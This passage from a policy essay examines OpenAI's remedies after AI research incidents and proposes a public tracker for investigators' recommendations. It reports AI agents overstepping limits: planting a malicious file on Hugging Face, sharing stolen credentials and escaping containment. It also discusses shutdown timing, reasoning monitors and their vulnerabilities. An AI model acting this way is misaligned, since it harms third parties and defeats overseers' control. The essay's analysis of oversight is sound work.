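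But the 35 seconds are counted only from when someone decides to stop a job. Under the August targets, OpenAI could take 30 minutes to send an alert after its monitors flag a concern, and staff could take another 30 to decide, for a total of about an hour. On 11 July, agents shared stolen credentials with one another 29 minutes after planting a malicious file on Hugging Face. The automatic stop for jobs that reach the internet would help in a case like that. A faster switch would not have helped on 27 June, because staff decided to let the test continue.

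Promises about alignment are the hardest to check because the plan sets no point at which they are complete. OpenAI admitted in November that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. After the breach, it built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. It could publish the result for every new research model so that readers can see whether the training is working.

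Companies may undo some of this progress to save computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Managers under pressure to release a model will be tempted to cut back on monitoring, so someone should check next year that the monitors are still running.

Very few outsiders have examined any of these remedies. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to validate key findings about the breach and suggest improvements, which is not the same as publishing a test of the completed remedies. METR's agreement for its July investigation excluded the remedies. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed them, as did a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of management but still part of the organisation.

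OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. Routine third-party testing comes just before release. But the company's worst known failures, the Hugging Face breach and the September escape, both happened earlier, in research, where OpenAI removes some safeguards and handles models that haven't finished safety training.

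OpenAI seems to accept part of this argument. Its October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing frontier training. It calls full safety cases, in which a company argues from evidence that a system is safe enough, "an aspirational north star". That description sets no deadline, so an investigator should ask which parts OpenAI will complete before its next large training run.

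### A public tracker for AI recommendations

A tracker could turn these lessons into a routine. Each recommendation would get a public entry with one of five labels:

| Label | What it means | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | The company will not do it and has published its reasons | The company; investigators may publish a reply |
| Accepted | The company has named an owner, a budget and a date | The company |
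| Done on paper | The rule or tool exists | The company, with evidence |
| Works when tested | It passed a test that the company did not run | The outside tester |
| Lapsed | The company missed its date, or the remedy failed a later test | The investigators |

Four rules would keep the labels honest.

**Every recommendation should come with a test of whether it has been carried out.** "Improve incident response" is too vague to check, so investigators could instead recommend stopping any research job within ten minutes of a severe alert. That limit is easy to check and includes the time people take to decide. If investigators can't think of a test, they should rewrite the recommendation.

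**Companies should have 30 days to accept a recommendation or explain why they refuse it.** The NTSB's 90 days would be too slow for a company that resumes tests two days after an outage. If a recommendation concerns a paused test, the company should respond before restarting it. Refusal has to be a respectable option, because inquiries make mistakes. If someone had been able to object to Texas's fibre requirement in this way before it became law, lawmakers might have chosen a rule that the state could enforce.

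**Outsiders should test the remedy without warning.** They could send OpenAI's on-call team a realistic alert modelled on the 27 June alert, without saying it was a drill, and time how long the job kept running. A few senior people would have to know, so that nobody called the police or shut down the company. The testers would publish whether the remedy passed and keep any working attack method private.

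A label should expire after a year or when a much more capable model arrives, because containment that worked for one model may not work for the next. The five-step list at the start of this process has no natural end, so Pitt's final progress report came too early.

On this scale, the shutdown system would be rated "done on paper". The monitoring of reasoning caught the September escape, but it could not be rated "works when tested" until an outsider confirmed that OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood Research staff found. The containment would have been rated "lapsed" in September and would need to pass an outside test before its rating could improve.

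A tracker may lead companies to lobby for easy recommendations and staff to spend time on paperwork instead of repairs. Investigators can limit both problems by making fewer recommendations. The Pitt Review made 92, which suited a whole country's flood defences, but one AI incident should rarely need more than ten. A short list also makes it harder for a company to claim plausibly that it lost track of a recommendation.

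Nobody could now make OpenAI fill in such a tracker. State reporting laws don't require a company to answer an outside investigator's recommendations. Until that changes, investigators could agree to do the work only if the company promises to reply publicly, then check again six months later and publish what they find. A company that wanted credit for inviting them in would find that condition hard to refuse.
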